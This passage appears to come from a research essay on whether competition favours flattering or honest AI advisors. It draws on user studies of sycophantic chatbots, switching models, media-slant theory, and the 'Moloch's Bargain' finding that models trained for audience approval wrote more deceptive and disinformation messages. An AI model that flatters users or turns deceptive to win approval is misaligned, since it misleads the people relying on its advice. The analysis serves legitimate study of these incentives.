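In separate tests, a simulated user repeatedly pressed each persona to accept a wrong answer. The objective persona finished with the correct answer 82% of the time, the ordinary one 60% and the strongly sycophantic one 9%. People therefore gave the lowest ratings to the persona that best resisted pressure. Their own discussions with the personas were about opinions, and nobody told them the test results, so they weren't knowingly choosing errors.

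Naveed and Fain also had 198 people revise two emails using feedback from one of the four personas. The objective persona led people to add more words than the mildly sycophantic one did, but the final emails were about equally good whichever persona people used. For short, easy tasks like these, a user would gain little from choosing the objective persona, even if she could see the results.

The clearest case of flattery losing is an earlier experiment, *Flattering to Deceive* (Carro, 2024), in which people answered factual questions with help from either the standard ChatGPT or a version designed to be sycophantic. They had to use it at first and could then choose whether to continue. People with the sycophantic version reported less trust in it and relied on it less when they had a choice. They could also check its answers, which makes q unusually high.

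### Why the results seem to conflict

Most of the conflict disappears when we look at what each study compared flattery with.

| Study | Subject | Against a neutral, critical or objective advisor | Against an ordinary chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | Personal conflicts | Flattery preferred | not tested |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Personal situations | Flattery preferred | not tested |
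| Hall and Hart, as reported by Lee | Relationships | Flattery preferred | About equal |
| Naveed and Fain | Policy opinions | Flattery preferred | No clear difference |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | Economic decisions | not tested | Ordinary slightly preferred |
| Carro | Factual questions | not tested | Ordinary preferred |

Flattery won every comparison in the third column and none in the fourth. Two studies made both kinds of comparison with the same participants and subject, and in each, flattery won the first kind but did not win the second. This is strong evidence that the result depends partly on which comparison is made.

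An ordinary chatbot also flatters its users, so it can't stand in for an honest advisor. In Naveed and Fain's tests, the ordinary persona agreed with the user's stated view 72–80% of the time on questions where a neutral one would agree about half the time. The fourth column therefore compares a lot of flattery with a moderate amount. This comparison gives developers a reason not to add more flattery, but it doesn't show that they could remove the existing flattery without losing users.

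The subject probably matters too. The formula predicts that flattery will do best on personal questions, where the user rarely learns who was right and agreement means most to her, and worst on factual questions that she can check. The studies at the two ends of the table fit this prediction. But they also used different comparisons, which could explain the difference instead, and the objective persona did badly even on policy questions that weren't about the participants' own lives.

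Conlon and Schwardmann's results are harder to explain by observability alone. Their participants rated each chatbot straight after deciding, with little or no chance to learn how the decision had turned out. Under the formula, they should have preferred more flattery, because q was near zero. They may have judged the advice by whether it told them anything they hadn't considered. Users can sometimes recognise uninformative advice before they see how it turns out, which gives honest advisors an advantage that the formula leaves out.

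They also let participants say which decisions they wanted to discuss with a chatbot. People asked for a chatbot more often for tasks that were complex or had a correct answer, and less often for moral ones. But the moral tasks were decisions such as how to split a few dollars with a stranger, where people have less pride at stake than in a quarrel with a friend.

#### Stated intentions and real choices

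Most participants in these studies only reported how they felt or what they would like to do next, and people don't always do what they say they will. Conlon and Schwardmann put participants' choice of chatbot into effect, but only for a random 1% of them and for one short conversation, and both chatbots were free. Carro's participants could stop relying on the model during the experiment, but they didn't have to find or pay for a better one.

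This difference doesn't explain the conflict very well. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, ratings and real choices both went against extra flattery. If people liked flattery but were embarrassed to admit it, we would expect their choices to favour it more than their ratings did. But none of these studies shows how much money or time users would give up, or how much inconvenience they would accept, to get honest advice.

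#### A preferred level of flattery

Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people like some flattery but not an unlimited amount. The simple formula can't produce that result. In it, each disagreement the advisor hides gives the user the same pleasure and reduces accuracy by the same amount on average, so the user should prefer either complete honesty or complete flattery.

Now suppose that she enjoys agreement less the more of it she hears. The first disagreement the advisor hides gives her 2a of pleasure, and the pleasure falls steadily to zero for the last. Suppose also that qV is 2.4a, the point at which she was indifferent between the honest advisor and the flatterer. Each hidden disagreement then loses her an average of 1a in noticed accuracy. She will be happiest if the advisor hides half its disagreements, like the partial flatterer described earlier. If she noticed only half as many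 outcomes, she would want it to hide three quarters of them. She would prefer complete honesty only if qV were at least 4.8a.

An advisor competing for such a user's approval would settle at the level of flattery she prefers. Its ratings would fall if it flattered her more or if it became honest, so a penalty for extra flattery isn't evidence that honest advisors outcompete sycophantic ones.

The evidence suggests that flattery's appeal levels off as flattery increases, rather than peaking and then falling sharply. Extra flattery lowered the rating of Conlon and Schwardmann's chatbot by less than a tenth of a point out of five, and Naveed and Fain's strongly sycophantic persona did not do clearly worse than its milder version. Naveed and Fain had only about 50 people per persona, so their study could have missed a modest difference. Carro's participants turned against flattery more clearly,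 but they were answering questions whose answers could be checked.

#### Kind disagreement

People may dislike honest advisors partly because of their manner. Naveed and Fain's personas differed in tone as well as in how much they agreed with users, so the low ratings for the objective persona could be a reaction to either. Ibrahim and colleagues used a second AI step to remove validating language from their neutral chatbot's answers, but an advisor doesn't need to remove such language to be honest.

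In their experiment with imagined disputes, Cheng and colleagues also varied tone independently of sycophancy, by rewriting some replies to sound like a close friend. Sycophancy did less to increase people's intention to use the AI again when replies were friendlier. The difference was only just statistically significant, but it suggests that warmth can replace some of the appeal of agreement.

If a kindly worded disagreement feels half as good as an agreement, the flatterer's advantage in the running example falls from 0.36a to 0.18a. The threshold falls from 2.4 to 1.2, so with V = 10a the user needs to notice only 12% of outcomes instead of 24%. Wording disagreements kindly therefore helps the honest advisor as much as doubling the share of answers that users check, provided that training it for warmth doesn't make it more sycophantic.

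### What users notice

Users often recognise that a chatbot validates them. In the longer study by Ibrahim and colleagues, participants rated the sycophantic chatbot as validating and the challenging one as challenging. But as in Hedrih's experiments, users often don't see validation as bias. Cheng and colleagues found that people described the sycophantic AI with words such as "objective" and "fair" about as often as they did the critical one. If users mistake agreement for objectivity, they may believe they are choosing the honest advisor.

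Users may distrust open praise more readily than plain agreement. Conlon and Schwardmann cite an experiment by Sun and Wang (2026) in which agreement increased trust in an AI when it came without flattery. An advisor that wants to please a suspicious user would do better to support her conclusion than to compliment her intelligence.

Knowing that chatbots can flatter doesn't seem to protect people much. Some of Conlon and Schwardmann's participants named sycophancy or flattery as a drawback of AI, but the ordinary chatbot had about the same effect on their decisions as on everyone else's. Cheng and colleagues suggest that pointing out sycophancy in a particular conversation might work better, since people stop trusting a confidant once they learn that the praise was insincere. Ibrahim and colleagues found that most people still chose the sycophantic style after trying all three, but the styles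 had no labels, so the study didn't test a warning.

### Three weeks and several years

Flattery might please people at first and then grow tiresome. In a three-week study, Ibrahim and colleagues tested this by assigning 1,364 people to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot were to have 12 conversations about personal matters, many involving something unwise they had done or might do.

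People felt better understood by the sycophantic chatbot than by the neutral one from the start, and the gap grew over the three weeks even though neither chatbot remembered earlier conversations. They also consistently found the sycophantic chatbot more helpful. Their good mood after each conversation, however, stayed level or declined slightly.

By the end, people with the sycophantic chatbot were almost as inclined to seek personal advice from it as from close friends and family. Their preference for friends and family was 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale than that of people with the neutral chatbot. The sycophantic chatbot's users also reported less satisfaction with their real social interactions (5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70), though they spent about as much time with other people. A flattering advisor may therefore make friends and family seem less appealing without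 giving better advice than they do.

The study shows that most people don't tire of a flattering chatbot within 12 conversations, but it is weaker evidence of whether they would choose to stay with one. Participants earned money for continuing and couldn't switch chatbots. In ordinary life, they could close a challenging chatbot that annoyed them or ask a different one for a second opinion. About 16% of those with a chatbot missed at least one session, with no clear difference between the three styles.

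Three weeks is also too short for much advice to prove right or wrong. Suppose the user in the running example asks one question in each of the 12 conversations and learns the outcome of one answer in ten, or about one outcome in total. On average, the flatterer will make 3.6 mistakes and the honest advisor 1.8, of which she will discover about 0.36 and 0.18. At four questions a week, she would need more than two years to collect the 49 outcomes required to tell the two apart. The study is a good measure of how much users enjoy agreement, but it ends before the harm from bad advice has had time to appear.

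Over several years, users' preferences could shift toward accuracy or toward flattery. A user whose flatterer encouraged her to leave a good job might come to value accuracy more. But if she felt better understood every month, the value of agreement, a, would also rise. If a rose by half, the share of outcomes that she has to notice would rise from 24% to 36% when V is ten times the original a. She could also keep both advisors, using the flatterer for comfort and the honest one for her taxes, which a study that assigns each person a single chatbot can't detect.

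Conlon and Schwardmann offer a little evidence about people who have chosen to use AI for longer. Talking to the ordinary chatbot moved participants who used AI at least weekly further from their initial leanings than it moved less frequent users. Experience may have taught the frequent users to look past the flattery and use the information. But they may also have become frequent users because they were already good at getting useful advice from AI, while people who found it less useful stopped asking.

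## What competition between advisors does

Competition gives unhappy users another advisor to go to. This helps honest advisors when users leave because they were misled, but it helps flatterers when users leave because they are tired of being told they are wrong.

### Two reasons to leave

Suppose an honest advisor and a flatterer share a market, and anyone who leaves one goes to the other. Each user asks one question per round. She leaves with probability α if her advisor disagrees with her, and with probability β if she discovers that its answer was wrong. Adding the two risks together gives these losses per round:

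- The flatterer never disagrees and is wrong 30% of the time, so it loses 0.30qβ of its users.
- The honest advisor disagrees 36% of the time and is wrong 15% of the time, so it loses 0.36α + 0.15qβ.

The market settles when equal numbers of users move in each direction. The honest advisor's share is then the flatterer's loss rate divided by the sum of both rates, whatever share it started with. With α = 0.05 and β = 0.2, this gives:

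| Outcomes discovered (q) | Flatterer's loss per round | Honest advisor's loss per round | Honest advisor's long-run share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 6.0% | 4.8% | 56% |
| Half | 3.0% | 3.3% | 48% |
| One in ten | 0.6% | 2.1% | 22% |

These users are four times as likely to leave over a known mistake as over a disagreement, but if they discover only half of the outcomes, most of them still end up with the flatterer. The honest advisor holds a majority only when 0.15qβ > 0.36α, or qβ/α > 2.4. The threshold for user satisfaction is the same, because both calculations weigh 15 fewer errors against 36 more disagreements.

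The model slightly disadvantages the honest advisor because it leaves out the possibility that a user might forgive a disagreement once she learns that the advisor was right. If she always forgives in such cases, the honest advisor's share rises from 56% to 63% when she learns every outcome, but only from 22% to 23% when she learns one in ten, because she then seldom finds out that the advisor was right.

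Easier switching doesn't necessarily help honest advisors. If α and β both double, the market reaches the same shares about twice as fast. But easier switching may well raise α more than β. Someone who would have to move years of records to a new accountant will put up with an irritating remark, though perhaps not a ruinous mistake. If she can switch with one tap, she may leave over the remark too. Doubling α alone cuts the honest advisor's share from 56% to 48%, even if users discover every outcome.

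Adding rivals doesn't necessarily help either. Suppose there are nine flatterers and one honest advisor, and users who leave pick one of the others at random. If users discover every outcome, the honest advisor has 25% more users than each flatterer, but only 12% of the market. If they discover one outcome in ten, its share falls to 3%. More rivals help if they are honest, or if they raise q by exposing each other's errors, as rival news outlets do in Gentzkow and Shapiro's model.

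### Why the market can split

Users differ in how much they mind disagreement and error. Suppose half of them are comfort seekers, with α = 0.1 and β = 0.05, and half are checkers, with α = 0.01 and β = 0.3. Suppose also that everyone discovers half of the outcomes. The honest advisor ends up with 16% of the comfort seekers and 63% of the checkers, or about 40% of the market.

Each advisor would lose its current users faster if it copied the other. About 80% of the honest advisor's users are checkers, and if it began to flatter, it would lose 3.7% of its users a round instead of 2.9%. About 70% of the flatterer's users are comfort seekers, and if it became honest, it would lose 3.6% a round instead of 1.9%. Both advisors can therefore survive indefinitely by serving different kinds of users.

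The split would be sharper if users remembered why they had left. In the simple model they keep switching, but a user who has tried both advisors could settle with the one that bothers her less. The honest advisor would then get every user whose qβ/α is above 2.4, and the flatterer would get the rest.

*User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) gives examples of both kinds of user. Some stopped having conversations with the AI when they noticed it flattering them, and used it only for practical tasks. Another wrote, "I prefer significant affirmation." The first group still used the AI, so their reaction wouldn't show up in a count of its users. The earlier finding that a little over half of participants chose the sycophantic chatbot also suggests that there is demand for both kinds of advisor.

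### Newspapers that tell readers what they believe

Newspapers face a similar choice between informing readers and pleasing them. Mullainathan and Shleifer (2005), in *The Market for News*, modelled newspapers that all receive the same facts and can slant a story by leaving some out. In their example, unemployment rises from 6.1% to 6.3%. Without stating anything false, one newspaper might run the headline "Recession Fears Grow" and quote a gloomy economist, while another might run "Turnaround in Sight" and quote a cheerful one.

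If readers want only information, newspapers report without slant, and a second newspaper only lowers the price. If readers also dislike news that contradicts their beliefs, the best-selling report is a weighted average of the facts and what readers already believe. Suppose readers think the economy is growing by 3%, the data show 1%, and readers dislike slant and contradiction equally. The newspaper will then try to give the impression that growth is 2%.

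When all readers share the same belief, a rival newspaper slants its reports exactly as a monopoly would. Mullainathan and Shleifer show that this can happen with any number of competing newspapers. Competition drives the price down to cost, but readers learn no more than they would from a monopoly.

When readers disagree, competition can make the slant worse. Suppose their beliefs are spread evenly between −1 and +1, and the true figure is 0. A single paper trying to sell to everyone aims at the middle and reports 0. Two rival papers aim at −1.5 and +1.5, beyond any reader's belief, and report −0.75 and +0.75 if they again give equal weight to their target and the true figure. They move apart because papers that differ more have less reason to undercut each other's prices. Mullainathan told Harvard Magazine (2006), in *The Market for News*, that as two firms move away from the centre, "they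 insinuate themselves more with their customers".

Someone who reads both papers can still get all the news if the papers slant in opposite directions, because one leaves out the bad news and the other leaves out the good. If both slant the same way, the less slanted paper contains everything in the other, so reading both adds nothing.

Mullainathan and Shleifer also warn that a more accurate newcomer may not correct an audience's mistakes. They discuss proposals to expand Western news in the Arab world and point out that its viewers are probably already sympathetic, and that existing networks might respond by becoming more extreme. An honest chatbot could have a similar problem if it mainly attracts people who already check the answers they get.

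Applied to AI advisors, this theory makes extreme slant less likely if the advisors are free. In the model, newspapers move apart to keep prices high, even though moving towards the centre would win them more readers. Two free chatbots have no prices to keep high but can still gain users by moving towards the centre. They therefore have less reason to slant their answers beyond what their users believe.

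The second, more worrying difference is that a chatbot can slant its answer towards each user separately, while a newspaper prints the same story for everyone. Each user is then like an audience that shares a single belief, and adding rivals doesn't reduce the slant for such an audience. Comparing sources also stops helping, because if a user tells two chatbots what she thinks and both lean towards her view, their omissions are likely to overlap.

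### Advisors with different biases

The benefit of reading two opposed newspapers suggests that users could get good advice from a market where every advisor is biased, as long as the biases differ. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) shows when this is possible.

One example is a doctor who consults AI advisors sponsored by drug companies. Suppose there are three drugs, each with its own company and advisor. Every advisor cares about the patient's health, but also gets a bonus of 0.3 if the doctor prescribes its sponsor's drug. Averaging the three advisors' goals adds 0.1 to the value of every drug, so the average ranks the drugs exactly as the doctor would.

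The theory requires that, for every possible choice and circumstance, some weighted average of the providers' goals match the user's goal, give or take a constant and a small error ε. No single provider has to share the user's goal. The weights needn't be equal, but they can't be negative. Mathematicians call the set of all such averages a convex hull.

In the simplest version of the game, each provider first fixes how its advisor will behave. The user then works out which advisor would do her the most good and uses only that one. The game is in equilibrium when no provider can gain by changing its own behaviour alone. Collina and colleagues prove that in any equilibrium, the user's payoff is at least what she would get from a perfectly aligned advisor, minus 2ε.

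To prove this, suppose she were doing much worse than that. Any provider could offer her a perfectly aligned advisor, and she would choose it. If no provider wants to, each must prefer the current outcome. But a weighted average of their goals is almost the same as her own goal, so they can't all prefer an outcome that is much worse for her.

A second theorem gives the same guarantee to a user who consults all the advisors, if a perfectly aligned advisor could have shown her the best choice. A third covers users who don't always pick the option that looks best, but allows some additional error.

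#### Why shared flattery breaks the guarantee

If the doctor has a fourth option, prescribing nothing, the average still adds 0.1 to every drug but adds nothing to this option. All three advisors are biased towards prescribing a drug, and no set of weights removes a bias they all share.

Flattery causes the same problem. Suppose a correct choice is worth 1 to the user, and every provider shares her goal but also gets a bonus g whenever she sticks to her first view. Every weighted average of their goals includes that bonus. The closest match to her own goal is off by g/2, so the theorem guarantees only that she does at most g worse than with an honest advisor. In the running example, a bonus of 0.15 lowers the guarantee from 85% to 70%, the same as she would get from a flatterer.

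That is only a lower limit, and a bonus of 0.15 wouldn't make every provider flatter her. A provider that switched from flattery to honesty would gain 0.15 from her better choices and lose 0.36g in bonuses, so flattery by everyone is stable only if g is above about 0.42. Above that level, a provider could still attract her by being honest, but it would lose more in bonuses than it gained from her better choices.

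Evidence suggests that AI models share a bias towards users. Conlon and Schwardmann's ordinary chatbot was about as sycophantic as the average of 54 other models. It raised significantly more arguments for the user's leaning than against it in 23 of 30 decisions, and did the reverse in only one. Naveed and Fain found that when users asked for feedback on a text and said they liked it, an ordinary model responded more to that hint than personas designed to be sycophantic did.

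Models differ in how much they flatter, but if they all flatter the user, no mixture of them can be neutral. The mixture closest to neutral puts all the weight on the model that flatters least. A single honest provider would satisfy the assumption that some weighted average is neutral, since all the weight could go to that provider, but the user would still have to recognise which provider it was.

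#### What the experiments test

Collina and colleagues tested whether a mixture of biased models comes closer to a person's goals than any single model. In one experiment, GPT-4.1-mini rated 1,000 ethical scenarios while playing an ordinary person with common sense. It then rated them again under 100 reworded versions of the same instructions, which stood in for imperfect attempts to match that person. The best weighted mixture had about half the squared error of the best single version. When the researchers used people's average film ratings as the target, the best mixture had about 70–75% less error.

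They also used nine language models to predict how individual Americans had answered opinion polls. Again, a weighted mixture usually came closer than the best single model. But with the film ratings, a simple average did worse than the best single model. The models may have shared errors, since independent errors tend to cancel out when averaged.

Collina and colleagues also rely on independent errors when they argue that a large market could satisfy the assumption by chance. If every provider aims at the user's goal but misses it randomly, the average gets closer to that goal as providers join. For a question with two choices and two possible truths, by their formula, about 1,000 providers are enough to be 95% sure that a simple average comes within 0.05 of the user's goal. A well-weighted average might need far fewer. However, adding providers wouldn't help if they had all learned to please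 users.

In a final set of simulations, up to six providers competed to be chosen by the user in small games with three to nine possible actions. The user always did at least as well as the theorem predicted and often better, and adding a second provider helped her significantly in most of the games. None of these tests covered a case where all the providers wanted to agree with her.

The simulated user also knows exactly how much good each advisor would do her, which real users don't know. The providers care about what she does even when she acts on a rival's advice. That describes a drug company better than a chatbot company that earns money from subscriptions. A company that cares only about being chosen would have good reason to be honest with a user who judged advisors by their accuracy, but to flatter one who judged them by how they made her feel.

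### Audiences that never find out

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested what happens when AI models compete for an audience that can't check anything. They trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. The process had four steps:

1. The model wrote two messages about the same product, candidate or news story.
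2. GPT-4o-mini played 20 different people, who each commented on the messages and picked one.
3. The researchers trained the model to write more like the version that most of them chose. In a second method, they also trained it to predict the comments.
4. GPT-4o checked messages from the original and trained models for deception and other harmful content.

*Moloch's Bargain* reports that a 6.3% increase in sales came with 14.0% more deceptive marketing. In elections, a 4.9% gain in votes came with 22.3% more disinformation and 12.5% more populist rhetoric. On social media, 7.5% more engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation. The paper's name refers to this exchange of good behaviour for competitive success.

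These figures need some care. The gains are percentage points above the 50% that a model would win against an equal rival, while the increases in deception are relative to a low starting rate. The sales and election figures also combine results from different models or training methods. The next table keeps each model's results together, all from the second method:

| Task and model | Share of contests won against the untrained model | Misleading messages before training | After training |
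|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% |

Deception doesn't seem to be the main reason the trained models won. In sales, misleading pitches rose by about 0.3 percentage points. Even if every additional misleading pitch won a contest the model would otherwise have lost, that would explain only a small part of the 5.9-point gain. Llama's social media posts became both more popular and less deceptive. Under the first method, Qwen's misleading pitches rose from 0.91% to 1.43%, but its sales hardly changed.

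It seems more likely that training made the messages more persuasive in general and increased false claims as a side effect. This is still bad for users, because a company that trains its model this way will supply more false claims whether or not they help the company. Harmful content rose in nine of the ten comparisons, even though the models had instructions to be truthful.

El and Zou also showed pairs of product descriptions to real people, who said in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%) that the trained Llama model's description made them more likely to buy. So the gain in persuasiveness wasn't limited to simulated customers.

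But the simulated customers in these experiments chose once between two messages, and never received a product or dealt with the seller again. In the switching model, this is like setting β to zero. One trained model advertised a watch case as soft silicone, although the product description didn't mention silicone. A real buyer might notice on opening the box, return the case and avoid the seller afterwards. The results therefore show how models change when they compete for immediate approval, but provide little evidence about whether reputation would prevent those changes.

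### Keeping a record of exaggeration

*Toward User-Centered Agentic Recommendation* (Zheng, Hong and colleagues, 2026) adds the missing memory. In its model, a user's software agent asks several competing platforms for recommendations. Each platform proposes an item and rates from 0 to 1 how well it suits her. Platforms can exaggerate without direct penalty, and the agent learns how well an item really suits her only if she chooses it.

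Without a record of past exaggeration, all the platforms can end up claiming the maximum value of 1. If every rival claims 1, a platform that gives a lower figure is less likely to be chosen. Suppose three platforms offer items really worth 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3. If all of them claim 1, the user can only choose at random, and gets 0.6 on average.

Now suppose her agent keeps a running average of how much each platform has exaggerated and subtracts it from the platform's next claim. Once it has learned that the three platforms exaggerate by 0.1, 0.4 and 0.7, it can correct their claims of 1 to the items' true values of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3. She can then choose well even if no platform becomes more honest.

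The agent learns about one platform at a time, so each new platform gives it more to learn. Zheng and colleagues prove that the average loss from exaggeration has an upper limit with two parts. One grows in proportion to the number of platforms and shrinks as the user makes more choices. The other depends on how much each platform's exaggeration varies, because the agent can't use a platform's record to correct for exaggeration that keeps changing. With the settings in their main experiments and steady exaggeration, the limit falls below 0.1 after about 270 choices with two platforms and about 2,100 with sixteen. These are worst-case figures, so users may benefit much sooner. In one test the benefit appeared after 128 rounds, while the theory could guarantee it only after 1,465.

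A wider choice of platforms can leave a user worse off at first. Suppose her usual platform always gives her items worth 0.5. She then gains access to 19 others, one with items worth 1 and 18 with items worth nothing, and all 20 claim that their items are worth 1. Zheng and colleagues show that her first ten choices will be worth at most 0.15 on average. She would have done better to stay with her usual platform, even though one of the new ones is twice as good.

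They also simulated 128 users over 4,096 rounds, with platforms that learned how much to exaggerate. Without records, users did worse on average than if they had stayed with their original platform, however many platforms there were. With records and 16 platforms, users were worse off on average after 64 rounds but had gained 0.048 on the 0-to-1 scale by the end, though about a third were still worse off.

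In a second market built from Amazon product data, keeping records again reduced the harm from exaggeration, but users did no better on average than if they had never switched platforms. The platforms' items were more alike in this market, so users had less to gain from comparing platforms.

The task would be harder for advice. The agent in the model learns the exact value of every item the user chooses, which amounts to a q of 1. If it could check only one answer in ten, it would need roughly ten times as many choices to build the same record. Each agent also learns only from its own user. If agents shared what they learned about the same advisor, each user would need to check fewer answers, provided the advisor treated all users alike.

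The agent must also record the value of what the user received, which is what Zheng and colleagues measure. A simpler agent might just ask whether she liked the answer. If she enjoys agreement, that agent would count disagreement against the honest advisor and gradually send her to the flatterer.

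## Track records among human advisors

Advisors in some professions have records going back decades, so researchers can study whether reputation kept them accurate. The professions differ in who pays for the advice and how soon anyone can check it.

| Advisor | Who pays | Who relies on the advice | When the outcome becomes clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit rating agency | The borrower it rates | Investors and regulators | Often years later |
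| Stock analyst forecasting profits | A brokerage | Investors | Within about a year |
| University teacher | The university | Students | In later courses |
| Freelancer in an online marketplace | The client | The client | Often when the job ends |

### Credit ratings and the reputation defence

A credit rating grades how likely a borrower is to repay, from AAA at the top to D for default. Moody's, Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch dominate the business. Becker and Milbourn (2011) explain in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* that investors originally paid for ratings, but borrowers have mostly paid since the early 1970s. The change coincided with the spread of cheap photocopying, which made it hard to stop subscribers from sharing the ratings they had bought. A high rating lets a borrower raise money more cheaply, so the agencies' customers want favourable ratings, while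 the investors who read them for free want accurate ones. Unlike a flattering chatbot, which misleads its own user, a rating agency that flatters its customer misleads investors.

The agencies have traditionally argued that doing this would damage the reputation their business depends on. A former Moody's executive said in 1995 that preserving the firm's track record was "our bread and butter". But investors learn slowly whether a rating was right. Many bonds get their first rating ten or even twenty years before they mature, and in Becker and Milbourn's data only about 1% of firms defaulted within three years of a given rating.

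The defence looked much weaker after 2007, when the agencies downgraded large numbers of structured products. These are bundles of loans, such as risky "subprime" mortgages, that banks divide into slices and sell to investors. *The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010) quotes an April 2007 email in which a rating analyst wrote that an investment "could be structured by cows and we would rate it".

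Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet (2009), in *Rating the raters*, asked whether concern for reputation alone could have kept the agencies honest. In their model it can do so only if a large enough fraction of an agency's income comes from sources other than rating complex products. In terms of the discipline condition, b ≤ q × δ/(1−δ) × f, this is probably because income from other work adds to what the agency would lose if investors stopped trusting it (f), but not to what it gains from inflating ratings (b).

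Suppose that inflating ratings would triple an agency's income from complex products, that investors detect the inflation 10% of the time (q = 0.1), and that δ = 0.9. If exposure would end all its business, the agency stays honest only if at least 55% of the income it would earn by rating honestly comes from other business. An agency that moves into a booming market for complex products can fall below 55% even if its managers' characters stay the same.

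In Mathis and colleagues' model, a rating agency that earns much of its income from complex products always has some chance of being too lax, and it is certain to inflate ratings once its reputation is good enough. Sobel described the same pattern of building trust and then exploiting it. Mathis and colleagues also found that the share of subprime mortgage securities rated AAA rose over eight years, other things being equal. That fits the model, but it would also have happened if the agencies had sincerely become too optimistic about house prices.

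### Trusting clients and shopping for ratings

Bolton and colleagues add two features to the story: some investors take ratings at face value, and issuers (the firms selling the investments) can see a rating before deciding whether to buy it. Their model with one agency runs as follows:

1. The agency announces its fee.
2. It examines the product, forms an imperfect judgement of whether it is good or bad, and shows the issuer a proposed rating.
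3. The issuer pays only if it wants the rating published, then sets a price.
4. Investors decide how much to buy.
5. The product pays out or defaults.

No issuer pays to publish a bad rating, so the agency earns its fee only by giving a good one. But if a product defaults and investors discover that the agency lied, they ignore its future ratings. The model assumes that investors always discover the lie after a default, which favors the view that reputation keeps agencies honest.

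Suppose bad products default 25% of the time and the agency is right 80% of the time when it judges a product bad. If it calls such a product good, the chance of exposure is 0.25 × 0.8, or 20%. Lying is therefore profitable if the fee is more than 20% of the future profits at stake. In a boom, the default rate for bad products might fall to 5%. The chance of exposure would then be 4%, and lying would be profitable if the fee were more than 4% of those profits.

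Booms may also bring in more trusting investors, and an issuer will pay more for a good rating when more people believe it. Both changes push the agency towards inflating its ratings. Bar-Isaac and Shapiro, in *Ratings Quality over the Business Cycle*, likewise argue that the value of a reputation changes with economic conditions, including fees, default rates and competition to hire analysts. Advisors may therefore be least reliable during booms, when their clients feel safest.

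Although a second agency gives investors another opinion, issuers also get another chance at the rating they want. If an honest agency is right 80% of the time, a bad product has a 20% chance of a good rating. With two such agencies working independently, the chance of at least one good rating is 36%, and the issuer can publish only that one. Bolton and colleagues find that, for a broad range of assumptions, the market works less well with two agencies than with one.

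The result holds even if two competing agencies are no more tempted to lie than a monopoly. A second good rating adds less to an issuer's sales than the first, so each of the two agencies has to charge less for a good rating than a monopoly would, and gains less by lying. But each also has less future business to lose if it is caught.

A person seeking reassurance can shop for advice in the same way. The honest advisor in the running example agrees with the user on 15% of the questions she gets wrong. If she asks three independent, equally accurate advisors, at least one will agree with her on 39% of those questions. If she remembers only the advisor who agreed, she gets some of the reassurance a flatterer would have given her, even though all three were honest.

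In 2008, New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, reached an agreement under which issuers pay the three rating agencies upfront, whatever rating they give. In Bolton and colleagues' model, this removes the incentive to inflate ratings, but issuers can still hide the ones they dislike, so Bolton and colleagues would also make agencies disclose every rating that an issuer requests. They warn that an agency with a guaranteed fee may put less work into being accurate, so they also want someone to oversee its methods.

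In Cole and Cooley's model in *Rating Agencies*, reputation makes ratings reflect sound assessments even when issuers pay, apart from the distortion caused by hidden ratings. They draw attention instead to regulators' reliance on ratings, which may mean that users don't always want the truth. A pension fund that may hold only bonds with good ratings can welcome a generous rating because it widens the choice of bonds. Investors who already own a bond may also prefer not to see it downgraded.

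### What followed Fitch's growth

Becker and Milbourn studied what happened to ratings when the two established agencies, Moody's and S&P, faced more competition. In the typical industry, Fitch issued fewer than one in ten bond ratings in 1997 and about a third by 2007. Its share grew faster in some industries than in others, so Becker and Milbourn could test whether the older agencies' ratings changed more where Fitch grew more. Their data covered 1995 to 2006 and included 1.1 million bond ratings, which they used to measure market shares.

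They found three changes where Fitch was stronger:

- **Higher ratings.** A typical increase in Fitch's share (one standard deviation, or about 14 percentage points) went with a one-step upgrade for roughly one firm in five. When they compared each firm only with itself and controlled for its finances, the estimate fell to one in nine and became less certain. For individual bonds it was about one in 17.
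- **A weaker link to market prices.** Ratings explained less of the difference in the interest rates that investors demanded from different borrowers.
- **Worse prediction of default.** In one analysis, firms with low ratings were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as firms with high ratings when Fitch's share was small, but only 2.2 times as likely when it was large.

The last result matters most to users because it concerns whether ratings distinguished good borrowers from bad ones. It is also probably less precise than the others, because defaults are rare.

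Following Klein and Leffler's theory, Becker and Milbourn argue that ratings rose because competition from Fitch cut the future profits that had given the older agencies a reason to be accurate. Ratings rose more for firms with more debt, which have the most to gain from a good rating.

Becker and Milbourn also examined other explanations. Fitch didn't grow faster in industries where borrowing or profits were rising. Issuers couldn't escape a low rating by going to Fitch, because Moody's and S&P rated nearly all US corporate bonds whether or not the borrower paid. Defaults hadn't become harder to predict, since firms' accounts predicted them as well as before. The researchers also repeated their analysis using the growth they would have expected from Fitch's 1995 market shares, so that later events in an industry couldn't be driving the result.

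However, in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, Bae, Kang and Wang (2015) dispute the increase in ratings. They used the same measure of competition but controlled differently for unobserved features of industries. They found no relation between Fitch's share and ratings, and concluded that competition doesn't inflate ratings. Becker and Milbourn had already allowed for permanent differences between industries, so the disagreement is probably about conditions that changed while Fitch was growing.

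The increase was modest and shrank as Becker and Milbourn added controls, so we can no longer safely say that competition from Fitch inflated corporate ratings. A finding about the level of ratings doesn't show whether they became worse at predicting default. But neither study supports the hope that a third agency would make the first two more accurate.

Evidence from other periods and markets is more favourable to reputation. Becker and Milbourn cite work by Covitz and Harrison on Moody's and S&P between 1997 and 2002, which found that concern for reputation outweighed conflicts of interest. They also cite a study of insurance companies' ratings, in which S&P's arrival as a second agency made ratings more informative. Perhaps one rival gives users an alternative while leaving both agencies enough profit to be worth protecting, and further rivals mainly reduce that profit. Becker and Milbourn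 similarly say that reputation seems to work best when competition is modest.

### Stock analysts and the rewards for optimism

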